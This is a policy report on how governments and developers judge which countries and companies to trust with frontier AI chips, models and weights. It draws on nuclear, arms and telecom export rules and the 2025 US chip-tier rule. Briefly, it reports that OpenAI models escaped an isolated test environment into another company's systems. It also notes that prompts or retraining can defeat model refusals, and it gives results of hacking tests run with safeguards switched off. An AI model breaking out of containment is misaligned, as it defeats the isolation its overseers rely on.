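# Deciding which countries and developers can be trusted with frontier AI

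## Which capability is at stake, who would receive it and who decides

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the means of building them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing software to answering expert questions in science. Some of these models can also find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks, which is a large part of why governments now treat access to them as a security matter. Governments and AI companies decide which countries may buy the chips, use the strongest models or take part in building them. Judging whether a country can be trusted with AI requires knowing what it would receive. For example, a ministry that sends questions to a model on someone else's servers is in a very different position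 from one that owns a copy.

Compute means the chips and data centers used to train and run AI models. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's servers, and the provider can monitor use and cut off access. Most chatbot users have only had hosted access. Some developers, currently mostly Chinese ones, publish their weights for anyone to download. Models released this way are called open-weight, and others are called closed.

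### Who builds frontier models

By the usual tests, two countries host frontier AI developers: the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places frontier development in those two countries as of 30 July 2026. It counts a country as a host if a company headquartered there has trained a general-purpose model with about 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps) or more, a threshold taken from California's Senate Bill 53. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere train and release general-purpose models, but both fall below the threshold. Applying it relies on outsiders' estimates of training compute, which is only a proxy for a model's quality. The model that Mistral released in October, for example, outperforms some advanced Chinese ones, according to *As the U.S. and China Form AI Blocs,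 Countries Are Increasingly Torn* (Associated Press, 2026).

The gap in hardware is harder to close. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in the unreviewed draft *Sovereign by necessity?*, estimate that the United States and China together account for about 90 percent of the compute behind frontier systems, and that the cost of the leading edge multiplies by two to three and a half each year. An Economist opinion piece, also published in The Straits Times as *AI has granted America vast new powers*, guessed that the United States has perhaps 15 times as much computing power as Europe. Britain and Germany have no powerful frontier model of their own.

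China comes second, by a margin that depends on the task. In July 2026 the British and American government testing bodies examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that, on 41 recent vulnerabilities in the V8 browser engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most severe outcome, while the most capable closed models did so for about twenty on average. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results compare the most the models can do, which is more than ordinary customers get. The tests also covered only hacking. Still, anyone with enough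 chips can now run a model that sometimes takes over a weakly defended network from start to finish.

### Five decisions, from the easiest to undo to the hardest

Frontier AI usually goes to a ministry, a bank, a research laboratory or a data-center company rather than to a country as such, so part of the assessment is whether the state could obtain what a company holds. A supplier can grant five things, which differ most in how much the supplier can take back.

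**Hosted access** is the easiest to undo. After a US government order of 12 June 2026, the American developer Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models worldwide, and it restored international access to the more widely used one on 1 July. When access ends, the customer still keeps the code it wrote and the software flaws it found. It may also have trained its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. American officials and companies accuse China of doing this on a large scale, which Beijing denies.

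**Early access to a restricted model** comes before a public release, or in place of one. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary scheme under which a developer can show a model with strong hacking abilities to the US government for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". A trusted partner is an organization that the developer and the government have chosen for early access. The provider can cut off this access as fast as any other, but it cannot take back what the partner has already learned. After a month with a model that finds unknown flaws, a partner will know about flaws that nobody else has patched, which would help a power grid operator defend its systems but would also help a hacking unit attack other people's. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's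 AI Whitelist* suggests that it is far from clear who qualifies.

**Chip sales** put hardware in the buyer's country. The seller can refuse later orders, and perhaps repairs, but the chips already delivered keep working. Buying chips also doesn't commit the buyer to using models from the seller's country. Saudi Arabia has a deal with the American chipmaker Nvidia to expand its computing, and in September the Saudi company Humain unveiled a platform built on a Chinese open model.

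**Joint development** gives a partner's engineers know-how that they keep after the project ends. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of the restrictions. AI companies face a similar problem with their own staff, because many of their researchers are foreigners. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, points out that the June order initially covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

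**Transfer of weights** is effectively permanent because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses, nobody can recall them after release. Users can also get round the built-in safeguards with further training or with prompts that defeat the model's refusals. Handing a copy to one government's guarded facility is a smaller step than publishing it, but only if the recipient keeps it secure, which the supplier no longer controls.

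The order of the middle items is debatable. Unlike chips, know-how does not wear out, but a country that has know-how and no chips cannot train much.

Nobody grants a state its own AI program, but outsiders can slow one by withholding chips or the machines that make them. Satellite navigation is a discouraging precedent for such restrictions. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis, and the Europeans, the Russians and the Chinese each built a system of their own (Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou), at a total cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that when one state controls something everybody needs, even its friends duplicate it, because assurances are never fully credible. Whether frontier AI goes the same way depends on how many states can afford to duplicate it. Going by the cost figures above, few can, but China is one of them. For China's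 program, then, the practical question is how long a restriction would delay it and how much effort the restriction would provoke.

### Who can say no

**The exporting government** has the most obvious veto. It can refuse licenses for chips and weights and, since June 2026, for the use of hosted models. The published rules don't show how far this power reaches. Executive Order 14409 expressly creates no mandatory licensing of models, but ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department used older export-control law to require Anthropic to get licenses. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order does not define its central term, "covered frontier model"; the director of the National Security Agency is to decide, through a classified process, which models qualify. Washington has strong leverage even over treaty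 allies. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as deciding which NATO members may use the models most capable of hacking. Other countries are exporters too. American developers need Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories, and Beijing could restrict the next generation of Chinese models.

**The developer** can withhold a model from a customer, a region or everyone. RUSI calls the resulting standards fragmented and ad hoc. Developers have less freedom to grant access than to refuse it. *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that relays The Telegraph and Politico, describes a recent British example. In late September 2026 the White House asked the large American companies to stop giving new models to the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests them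 for dangerous abilities. The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1. Washington had reversed its position by 12 October.

**A group of states** can withhold membership and coordinate controls so that a buyer refused by one seller does not simply go to another. The main American-led group, Pax Silica, dates from December 2025 and concerns the supply chains behind AI. In November 2026 the United States and nine participants, including Britain, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The G7 has discussed access to the models themselves, and unnamed sources in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* described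 a plan to give trusted partners access. China has its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it presents as open to all.

**The buying country** is often the weaker party, but it can withhold its market, electricity, minerals and political alignment. Anthropic says that 80 percent of its consumer use is outside the United States, a figure it has reason to advertise. Kazakhstan, which has cheap power and critical minerals, joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and became a founding member of the Chinese organization three weeks later. A Japanese scholar told the Associated Press that Japan, a close American ally, will not rule out cheaper Chinese models for low-risk work. Buyers also have to assess suppliers. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

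### Four questions inside the word "trust"

In this report, a responsible actor is a government or developer that is likely to use a capability within stated limits, can secure it, and answers to someone who can stop it. An assessor therefore has four questions to answer, one for each of these conditions and a fourth about whether they will hold over time.

The main worry about an actor's intentions is authoritarian misuse, which means a government's use of AI to repress its population, entrench its rule or coerce others. An elected government can meet this definition, because it depends on how a government uses AI.

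Oversight is the power of courts, legislatures, auditors, the press or other bodies to discover and stop misuse by a government. A government's intentions are hard to observe and can change with a new minister. It is easier to find out whether a court can order an agency to hand over its records.

*Can it secure the capability?* A government with good intentions but poor computer security in effect shares its model weights with whoever breaks in. Developers can also lose control of a model without meaning to. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment that the company believed was isolated and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame human decisions, namely reduced safeguards and poor isolation, and object to talk of models "going rogue".

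Institutional stability is the likelihood that the laws, oversight and policies behind an assessment will still hold later. It matters more when a developer hands over weights than when it provides hosted access, which it can reconsider next month. The assessment behind a transfer of weights has to hold for as long as the weights are dangerous. Developers' own policies may also shift under government pressure, meaning the legal orders, contract terms, threats or favors by which a state changes what a company builds, releases or refuses.

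### Regime, alliance and conduct

Governments rarely work through all four questions and instead rely on simpler criteria. A regime criterion is based on how a country governs itself, an alliance criterion on which countries it sides with, and a conduct criterion on what it has done with the capabilities it already has. Regime and alliance criteria lead naturally to country-specific restrictions, which depend on the recipient's country, nationality or ownership. A conduct criterion fits better with end-use control, which limits what a recipient may do with a capability, wherever the recipient is from.

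The shortcuts give different answers for India. V-Dem, a Swedish research project that measures democracy, classifies India as an autocracy in its 2026 report, according to Democracy Without Borders, while the United States counts it as a partner in Pax Silica. A strict regime rule would deny India what the alliance rule gives it. A conduct rule could go either way, because it would depend on evidence about Indian surveillance and export enforcement, which the other two rules don't require. Under the State Department's stated test for Pax Silica, a country cannot be a trusted partner while "substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision". That test concerns alignment and doesn't mention elections or police powers. Kazakhstan's double membership suggests that Washington has not yet enforced even this test.

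A regime rule needs a way to determine which countries are democracies, and two sources dominate. One is Freedom House, an American organization that scores the rights people enjoy in practice. Its analysts answer 25 questions about each country, each worth 0 to 4 points, for a maximum of 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties (Freedom House, 2026). For the 2026 edition, 134 analysts proposed scores and defended them in meetings with staff and 28 advisers until the group reached a consensus. Analysts start from the previous year's score and normally change it only in response to a real event. Freedom House admits that some subjectivity is unavoidable. The scores cover conditions within a country's borders, so a government that coerces foreigners but leaves its own citizens alone would lose few points.

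V-Dem splits democracy into 531 indicators. Experts, typically five per country and year, rate the indicators that require judgment. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 85 percent of the experts are academics and about two thirds are nationals or residents of the country they rate. A statistical model estimates how reliable each expert is and how strictly each one uses the scale, partly from their ratings of invented countries. V-Dem combines the results into indices. The basic one, the Electoral Democracy Index, combines five components, each scored from 0 to 1: elected officials (E), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), suffrage (S) and freedom of expression (F).

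Index = ½ × (E × C × A × S × F) + ½ × (E/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + F/4)

A low score on any one component pulls the product down sharply, while the weighted average lets high scores elsewhere compensate. A country that scores zero on clean elections and perfectly on everything else ends up with 0.375, while a country that scores 0.8 on all five components gets about 0.56. Another index, for liberal democracy, adds equality before the law and the constraints that courts and legislatures place on the executive, so it comes closest to measuring who can stop a government.

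V-Dem publishes each estimate with a range that has a 68 percent probability of containing the true value, according to its model, and is confident that two scores differ only when their ranges do not overlap. An access rule with a single cut-off would sometimes separate two countries based on a difference that V-Dem does not regard as established. Limiting access to democracies would also exclude about half the world's countries, since V-Dem counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Requiring *liberal* democracy would exclude the largest exporter, the United States, which lost that status in the same report for the first time in over 50 years, according to the summary in beSpacific's *Democracy Report 2026*.

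## Criteria used for nuclear technology, arms and telecom suppliers

Exporters of reactors and weapons have had to judge foreign governments for decades, and none of the main export rules limits sales to democracies. Most of the conditions concern how the buyer will use the goods and whether anyone can check. Telecom rules address the reverse problem of whether a buyer can safely depend on a foreign seller. AI raises both problems, because the US government is concerned about who gets American models and French officials fear that it could switch them off.

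### Nuclear technology

American companies may not sell a reactor or its fuel to another country until the two governments have a cooperation agreement that meets section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The section, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, sets nine conditions. The buyer must promise not to use anything it receives for a nuclear explosive or any other military purpose. It must guard the material and get American consent before enriching it, extracting plutonium from it or passing it on. If the buyer tests a nuclear device or ends its inspection agreement, the United States may demand everything back.

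Some of the conditions cover more than the goods sold. A country outside the five recognized nuclear powers must open all its peaceful nuclear activities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), including those that involved no American company, a requirement known as full-scope safeguards. Inspection of the American material continues for as long as the buyer holds it, even after the agreement has ended. The same conditions apply to any plant the buyer later builds with sensitive American know-how, but none of the conditions on the list concern the buyer's elections or courts.

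The State Department negotiates a nuclear cooperation agreement, the Energy Department must concur, and the Secretary of State writes an unclassified assessment of the proliferation risk with a classified annex. The president must then determine in writing that the agreement poses no unreasonable risk to security. Congress then has 90 days of continuous session to review the agreement, which takes effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. The president can veto that resolution, and overriding the veto requires two thirds of both houses.

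A president who thinks a condition would do more harm than good can exempt a partner from it. The agreement then takes effect only if Congress votes for it, whereas it would normally take effect unless Congress voted against it. The law allows for political interests to override the test occasionally, but makes the override public and harder to pass.

Other exporters work through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. The main exporters formed it after India exploded a device in 1974 containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Under the group's guidelines, a supplier should obtain the recipient government's assurance against explosive use, require physical protection and control re-export. Since 1992 it should also insist on full-scope safeguards. The guidelines are not legally binding. Each member applies them to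 its own exports, and the group changes them by consensus.

India could not meet the safeguards condition. It had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes only countries that tested before 1967 as nuclear powers, and its weapons program was closed to inspectors. In 2005 the Bush administration decided to pursue nuclear trade with India anyway. Congress passed an India-specific waiver in December 2006. The suppliers' group granted its exemption in September 2008, after Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had held out against it, and Congress approved the agreement that October. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian and military nuclear sites, put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, continue its moratorium on testing and not spread enrichment technology.

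Supporters of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India argued that India had not passed its technology on to others and that inspectors would now enter reactors they had never seen. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs, and that countries which had given up nuclear weapons to get civilian technology would feel cheated. Both sides can be right. India's export record was evidence of its conduct, but Washington also wanted a strong partner in Asia, and nobody can say whether India would have won the exemption on its record alone. Pakistan, with a worse record, asked the group for similar treatment and did not get it, although China went on building reactors there under what it called an earlier deal. The exemption lets India buy from the group's members, but when India applied to join in 2016, China objected that it was still outside the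 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Arms

EU governments license arms exports one at a time, using eight criteria in Common Position 2008/944. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025) contains the current wording. Four of the criteria require a government to refuse a license if the export would break an embargo or treaty, if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the equipment for internal repression or serious violations of the laws of war, if the export would provoke or prolong a conflict inside the destination country, or if there is a clear risk that the buyer would use the equipment aggressively against a neighbor.

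The other four criteria are factors to take into account: the security of EU members and their allies, the buyer's record on terrorism and international law, the risk of diversion, and whether the purchase would seriously hamper the buyer's development. Alliances therefore count, but under the text, concern for allies' security must not weaken the human rights criterion. The diversion criterion, which could be applied almost unchanged to exports of advanced chips, covers the buyer's ability to protect the technology, its export controls, its record of honoring re-export conditions and the risk of reverse engineering.

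The Arms Trade Treaty applies a similar logic worldwide, though with gaps. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2021) counted 110 states parties that year. The United States, the largest arms exporter, signed the treaty but never ratified it. In a hypothetical case under the treaty, a member state's licensing office receives an application to sell 40 armored vehicles to a foreign interior ministry whose police fired on demonstrators two years earlier.

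**Prohibition.** Under Article 6, reproduced in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Arms Trade Treaty* (2015), the office must refuse the sale if it would breach a UN arms embargo or another treaty obligation. It must also refuse if it *knows* that the buyer would use the vehicles for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. No benefit can outweigh these bans. The campaign coalition Control Arms (2026) argues that officials cannot avoid the knowledge test by choosing not to look, and must gather the information reasonably available to the state as a whole, including the findings of UN investigators. In the invented case there is no embargo, and one shooting does not establish that the ministry is planning crimes against humanity, so Article 6 does not bar the sale.

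**Risk assessment.** Article 7 requires the office to assess whether the vehicles would undermine peace and security, and whether the buyer could use them for serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organized crime. The office must also consider the risk of violence against women and children. The human rights risk is high because the same ministry has already committed such violations.

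The office then has to consider measures that would reduce the risk. The treaty mentions confidence-building measures and programmes the two states develop together. For this sale, the exporter might propose that only the border guard receives the vehicles and that the exporter's officials may inspect them every year.

If an "overriding risk" remains after these steps, the exporting state must refuse the export. The treaty does not define "overriding", so two honest officials could reach opposite decisions on the same case. If new information emerges after approval, the treaty only encourages the state to reassess.

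The same application would probably be refused sooner under the EU criteria. The human rights criterion requires refusal if there is a *clear* risk, and it treats any evidence that the end-user has already used similar equipment for repression as relevant. It also has no separate mitigation step in which a buyer's promises might lead to approval.

Both systems leave each government to judge its own exports, in which its arms industry has a stake. In September 2024 Britain, whose national criteria derive from the EU's, concluded that there was a clear risk that Israel might use British equipment in serious violations of humanitarian law, and it suspended about 30 licenses. Despite that finding, the government openly made an exception for F-35 fighter parts that went into a shared international pool. Israel could draw on the pool, but stopping the parts would have disrupted other allies' fleets.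 The High Court declined to overturn the exception in June 2025.

### Telecom suppliers

Telecom regulators could not settle the argument over Huawei by inspecting equipment, because a supplier can ship a secure product and change it later with a software update. Trust therefore depends on who can give the supplier orders. The Prague Proposals, a non-binding statement from a May 2019 conference of some 30 governments, advised buyers to consider a third country's influence over a supplier, including that country's model of governance and whether it had joined agreements on cybersecurity and data protection.

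The EU's 5G toolbox of January 2020 made this more concrete. Its supplier profile covers links to the home government, ownership, the home state's ability to exert pressure, and its legislation, especially where no legislative or democratic checks exist. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, published criteria the same year that add business practices and technical security. Under these criteria, a supplier is more trustworthy if its home country has an elected government and independent courts, and less trustworthy if it must obey state directives without any means of appeal, a condition obviously aimed at China's intelligence law.

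This is the closest any of the older systems comes to judging suppliers by their country's form of government, but it is narrower than a democracy score. Elections matter here because countries that hold them tend to have courts where a company can challenge government orders. A supplier from a country whose elected government issues secret orders that can't be appealed would also do badly.

Each national government judged suppliers for itself, and many avoided doing so. By June 2023, ten of the EU's 27 members had used their powers to restrict high-risk suppliers. Germany, which exported heavily to China and already had a lot of Huawei equipment in place, gave its operators until the end of 2026 to clear it from their core networks and until 2029 for the systems that manage the antennas. Britain admitted Huawei to part of its 5G network in January 2020 and banned it in July, a step the United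 States had been demanding. The ban followed a change in American sanctions rather than in Chinese law. After that change, British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for products built without American chip technology.

The European Commission wants to take over part of the assessment of suppliers. According to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026), the Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act on 20 January 2026 that covers "non-technical risks", meaning the likelihood that a third country could influence a supplier to disrupt a service or plant hidden weaknesses. Hogan Lovells' *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal* reports that assessors would examine the country's laws on access to data and components, its cybersecurity policies and past cyberattacks attributed to it.

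The Commission could then designate a country "as posing cybersecurity concerns". Mondaq's *European Commission announces new cybersecurity package* gives the threshold as a serious and structural risk. The Commission would designate the country through an implementing act, a legal instrument it adopts under powers in the main law. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the Commission could also designate individual suppliers and the key assets that need protecting, and that EU law has had no comparable framework for non-technical risk until now.

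According to Jones Day's *EU Commission proposes revised Cybersecurity Act to bolster EU cyber resilience* (2026), a supplier can be classed as high-risk either because the Commission singles it out or because it is based in a designated country. The second route uses evidence about a country's legal system to restrict every supplier based there, so a well-run company would have little chance to show that it is different.

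The proposal does not name China, as PV Tech's *EU’s revised cybersecurity law targets ‘high risk’ suppliers* points out. The framework covers 18 sectors, but the Commission's press statement outlined mandatory removal only for telecoms. TechRepublic's *EU's New Cybersecurity Act Could Ban High-Risk Suppliers* mentions substantial friction with member states before the proposal was published. In February 2026 the proposal still had to go through the whole legislative procedure, in which governments that avoided these decisions at home will have a vote.

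Read literally, the definition of non-technical risk covers more countries than China. In Anthropic's shutdown of June 2026, a third country's influence over a supplier disrupted a service in Europe. The Commission is not expected to designate the United States, but if it never considers doing so, its list will reflect Europe's alliances as much as the risks countries pose.

### What carries over to AI

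AI hardware fits the nuclear model fairly well because it can be counted. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He proposes an AI equivalent of nuclear full-scope safeguards, under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified how it regulates frontier AI. The proposal assumes that AI progress will keep requiring enormous amounts of compute, and he concedes that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken the case for it.

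The return clause would not work for model weights because they can be copied. Inspectors can weigh the reactor fuel a government hands back, but a supplier has no way to recall every copy of a model's weights. A thief can also copy the weights without removing anything from the supplier's inventory. The nuclear conditions on guarding material and on re-export therefore matter more for weights than for uranium, and breaches are harder to detect. The clause on plants built with American know-how has a natural counterpart for distilled models, but it is difficult to prove where a distilled model came from. Belfield describes chips that would start a training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. These might restore some control over the hardware, but the technology still needs research.

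Hosted access gives an AI supplier more control than an arms exporter has. The exporter cannot disable a rifle after learning of a massacre, and must rely on journalists or satellites for evidence of how the buyer used it.

The nuclear and arms processes are also slow. Congress has 90 days to review a nuclear agreement, three times the maximum early-access period under Executive Order 14409, and the EU need not review its arms criteria until April 2030. That pace suits data centers, which last for years. For access to a particular model, governments would do better to agree on the conditions in advance, so that they only have to decide whether a recipient meets them.

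Private AI developers have no close counterpart in nuclear and arms rules. Under those rules, a government licenses a company and then focuses on the buyer. AI developers decide what their models refuse to do and can change that after delivery, so even a trustworthy buyer is poorly protected if the developer is careless or gives in to its own government. Telecom rules are a better precedent for judging developers.

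The arms rules also need adapting because AI models have so many uses. Almost any capable model *could* facilitate a human rights violation, just as a telephone could, so a test based on what is possible would exclude everybody. It is more useful to consider what the end-user has already done with similar technology, as the EU does. European governments must already apply their arms criteria to listed dual-use goods when there are serious grounds to believe that the customer is an army, a police force or a similar body.

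### Two lists made for AI

Belfield's paper also lists seven properties that a project to build advanced AI should have. The project should be *legitimate*, meaning that people widely accept the process as fair and that the benefits spread broadly. It should be *secure* against theft and *safe*, with nothing put into use before rigorous testing. It should be *non-adversarial*, to avoid a race that tempts everyone into shortcuts, and *peaceful*, to avoid frightening another state into conflict. It should also be *feasible* and *not prone to misuse* by those who run it, including misuse to concentrate power inside a democracy.

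He ranks three kinds of Western project on each property: those run by private companies, by a single government, and by a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies. The partnership ranks first on five properties, second on security and last on feasibility. The government project ranks first on security but last on misuse, race dynamics and peace. The private project ranks last on legitimacy, security and safety.

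The researcher says these rankings are his own judgment and that the field has no consensus. They compare types of project rather than particular countries. His case for the partnership's legitimacy depends on several democratically accountable governments checking one another, so it would be weaker if the leading member stopped accepting checks. Still, the list separates criteria that people often merge, so a secret government program with excellent guards could score very well on security and very badly on misuse.

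*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) scores 135 countries out of 100 on how their governments protect people from harm by AI. It gives equal weight to five dimensions: inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, labor and skills, trust and safety, and the use of AI in public services. Within each dimension, government policy counts for 60 percent, background conditions such as the rule of law for 30 percent, and civil society activity for 10 percent. Local researchers collected the evidence, which covers November 2023 to September 2025.

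A separate indicator records whether the government has used AI in unacceptable ways, such as mass biometric surveillance, social scoring or influence operations. Researchers could log one instance per category. The index multiplies a country's average by 0.96 for one category, 0.93 for two, 0.91 for three and 0.90 for four or more. The published figures are detailed enough to calculate the number of categories from the final score.

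| Country | Rank | Average before penalty | Categories of misuse (calculated) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4 | 75.6 | 2 | 70.3 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 72.3 | 2 | 67.3 |
| United States | 27 | 57.4 | 2 | 53.3 |
| China | 42 | 48.4 | 4 | 43.6 |
| India | 46 | 44.9 | 2 | 41.8 |
| United Arab Emirates | 55 | 40.1 | 1 | 38.5 |

All six governments have at least one documented case of AI misuse, but the penalties are hard to use. China has cases in the maximum number of categories and still ranks above India. The Emirates receive a smaller penalty than Britain, which doesn't necessarily mean that they misuse AI less. Adams and colleagues warn that countries with little independent scrutiny may have unreported cases, while open ones look worse because evidence comes out. Because the index counts one instance per category, a single police trial also carries the same penalty as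 a nationwide system. The index states that serious violators can still score well.

None of this makes it a bad index, but it does not measure whether a country is fit to hold frontier capabilities. It leaves out the conduct of AI companies and does not assess individual systems. Much of the score comes from areas such as AI literacy, children's rights and environmental policy, which matter to citizens but reveal little about whether a ministry can protect model weights from theft. China outscores the United States on trust and safety, 64 to 59, in a dimension that gives most weight to written frameworks and official initiatives. Some of the underlying data is more useful than the total. For instance, only 18 percent of countries have frameworks that require the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems, and where a country has adopted an AI framework of any kind, the researchers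 found evidence of implementation in only 55 percent of cases.

### The five tests

The older systems and the two AI lists overlap enough to suggest a short set of tests. The set deliberately leaves out alliance and commercial interest. Both will influence any real decision, but a government that wants to make an exception for an ally should first complete an assessment that ignores the alliance, then make the exception openly, as section 123 requires. Belfield's concern about how rivals would react also belongs in that later decision.

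- **Misuse risk:** how likely authoritarian misuse is, judged mainly by what the government has done with similar tools. The arms criteria are the model.
- **Oversight:** whether anyone could discover such misuse and stop it. The telecom criteria come near to this, but they look mainly at whether a company can resist the state, and citizens need protection too.
- **Institutional stability:** whether the other answers will last. Nuclear law deals with this best, with inspections that outlast the agreement.
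- **Government pressure on developers:** how far a state can push a developer, and whether the developer can refuse or appeal. This applies to the supplier's government as much as to the recipient's.
- **Developer conduct:** whether the company keeps its own safety commitments and protects its models from theft and loss of control. The older systems offer the least help here.

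## How countries have been sorted for AI chips and models since 2025

Since the start of 2025, the United States has tried sorting chip buyers by country, by order size, by where the company is headquartered, and by what a data center does with its chips. Access to the most capable models follows a separate and much less public process. Chinese policy also matters, but the chip rules are American because American companies design most of the chips.

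### The three tiers of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, published the AI Diffusion rule in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, but relaxed that requirement for some. The preamble to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists the dangers that worried officials: military and intelligence uses, easier development of weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and human rights violations such as mass surveillance.

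The top tier contained the United States and 18 others, usually called the 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The BIS (2025) regulation let companies with both their headquarters and their data centers in these places import chips without an individual license. The companies first had to certify that they would not transfer the chips to outsiders or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models.

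The bottom tier contained Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS applied a "presumption of denial" to this tier, meaning it would reject an application unless the applicant showed a good reason for an exception.

Everyone else was in the middle, from Poland and Portugal to India, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. BIS presumed approval for these countries until they reached a cap, and refused after that. It measured the cap in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Each country could receive 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that 12 million TPP is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. At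 that rate, the cap was roughly 49,000 chips per country. A government that gave Washington security assurances could have its cap raised by up to 100 percent.

The cap hardly affected small buyers. Each customer in the middle tier could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 chips, without a license, and BIS counted only licensed chips toward the country's total.

The rule also created a license requirement for model weights. It exempted published weights and any model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open-weight model, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. Above the threshold, BIS's default was to deny a license for any recipient headquartered outside the 19 places in the top tier. Customers in the middle tier, which covered most of the world, could still use the same models through hosted access. This distinction was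 sensible because hosted access can be withdrawn later, unlike a copy of the weights.

The country list is harder to defend as an assessment, because the regulation contains no test that another ally could pass to join the 18 in the top tier. A middle-tier government could negotiate a larger cap, and its companies could apply for a special status, but the country would remain in the middle tier.

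### What data-center operators had to prove

That special status was called "validated end user". BIS examines a company in advance, and the company may then import chips for its data centers without separate licenses. BIS offered two versions of the status.

A *universal* validated user had to have its headquarters in a top-tier country. It could build anywhere outside the bottom tier, but it could keep at most 25 percent of its AI computing power in countries outside the top tier, and at most 7 percent in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

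A *national* validated user could come from the middle tier. It needed a separate authorization for each country in which it operated, as well as an arrangement between that country's government and Washington. Its allowance started at 633 million TPP in early 2025 and rose to 5.06 billion by 2027, or roughly 317,000 chips. The 2027 allowance was more than six times the ordinary cap of 790 million TPP for a whole country, and it did not count toward that cap. A middle-tier country could therefore obtain far more chips than the cap allowed, provided that its companies could pass the examination and its government was willing to make an arrangement with Washington.

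An accredited outside assessor had to certify every year that the data center met the security standard the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud services. The server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an alarm system that brought a response within 15 minutes. The operator had to keep advanced model weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If a thief could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, reviewed interface.

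The company also had to have no ties to foreign military and intelligence users. It had to remove advanced chips and networking equipment made by companies from bottom-tier countries, and report any investors from those countries. People who had worked for the government or army of a bottom-tier country could not enter the data center unescorted.

An applicant also needed a track record of respecting human rights, or a credible plan to do so, and had to ensure that nobody used the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance, abusive genetic collection or other repression. BIS could inspect records on site and withdraw the status.

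These conditions covered misuse risk and security better than anything the US government has applied to AI since, but they were weak where the host government is the problem. For example, the operator needed procedures to prevent the seizure of its chips, but a company can't do much if the host government sends the police to take them. BIS would have relied on that government's promise, and the conditions didn't require that a court in the country be able to enforce it. They also required a "credible plan" for human rights, which is easy to write.

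### Twenty-two months on the books

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Officials were told not to enforce it.

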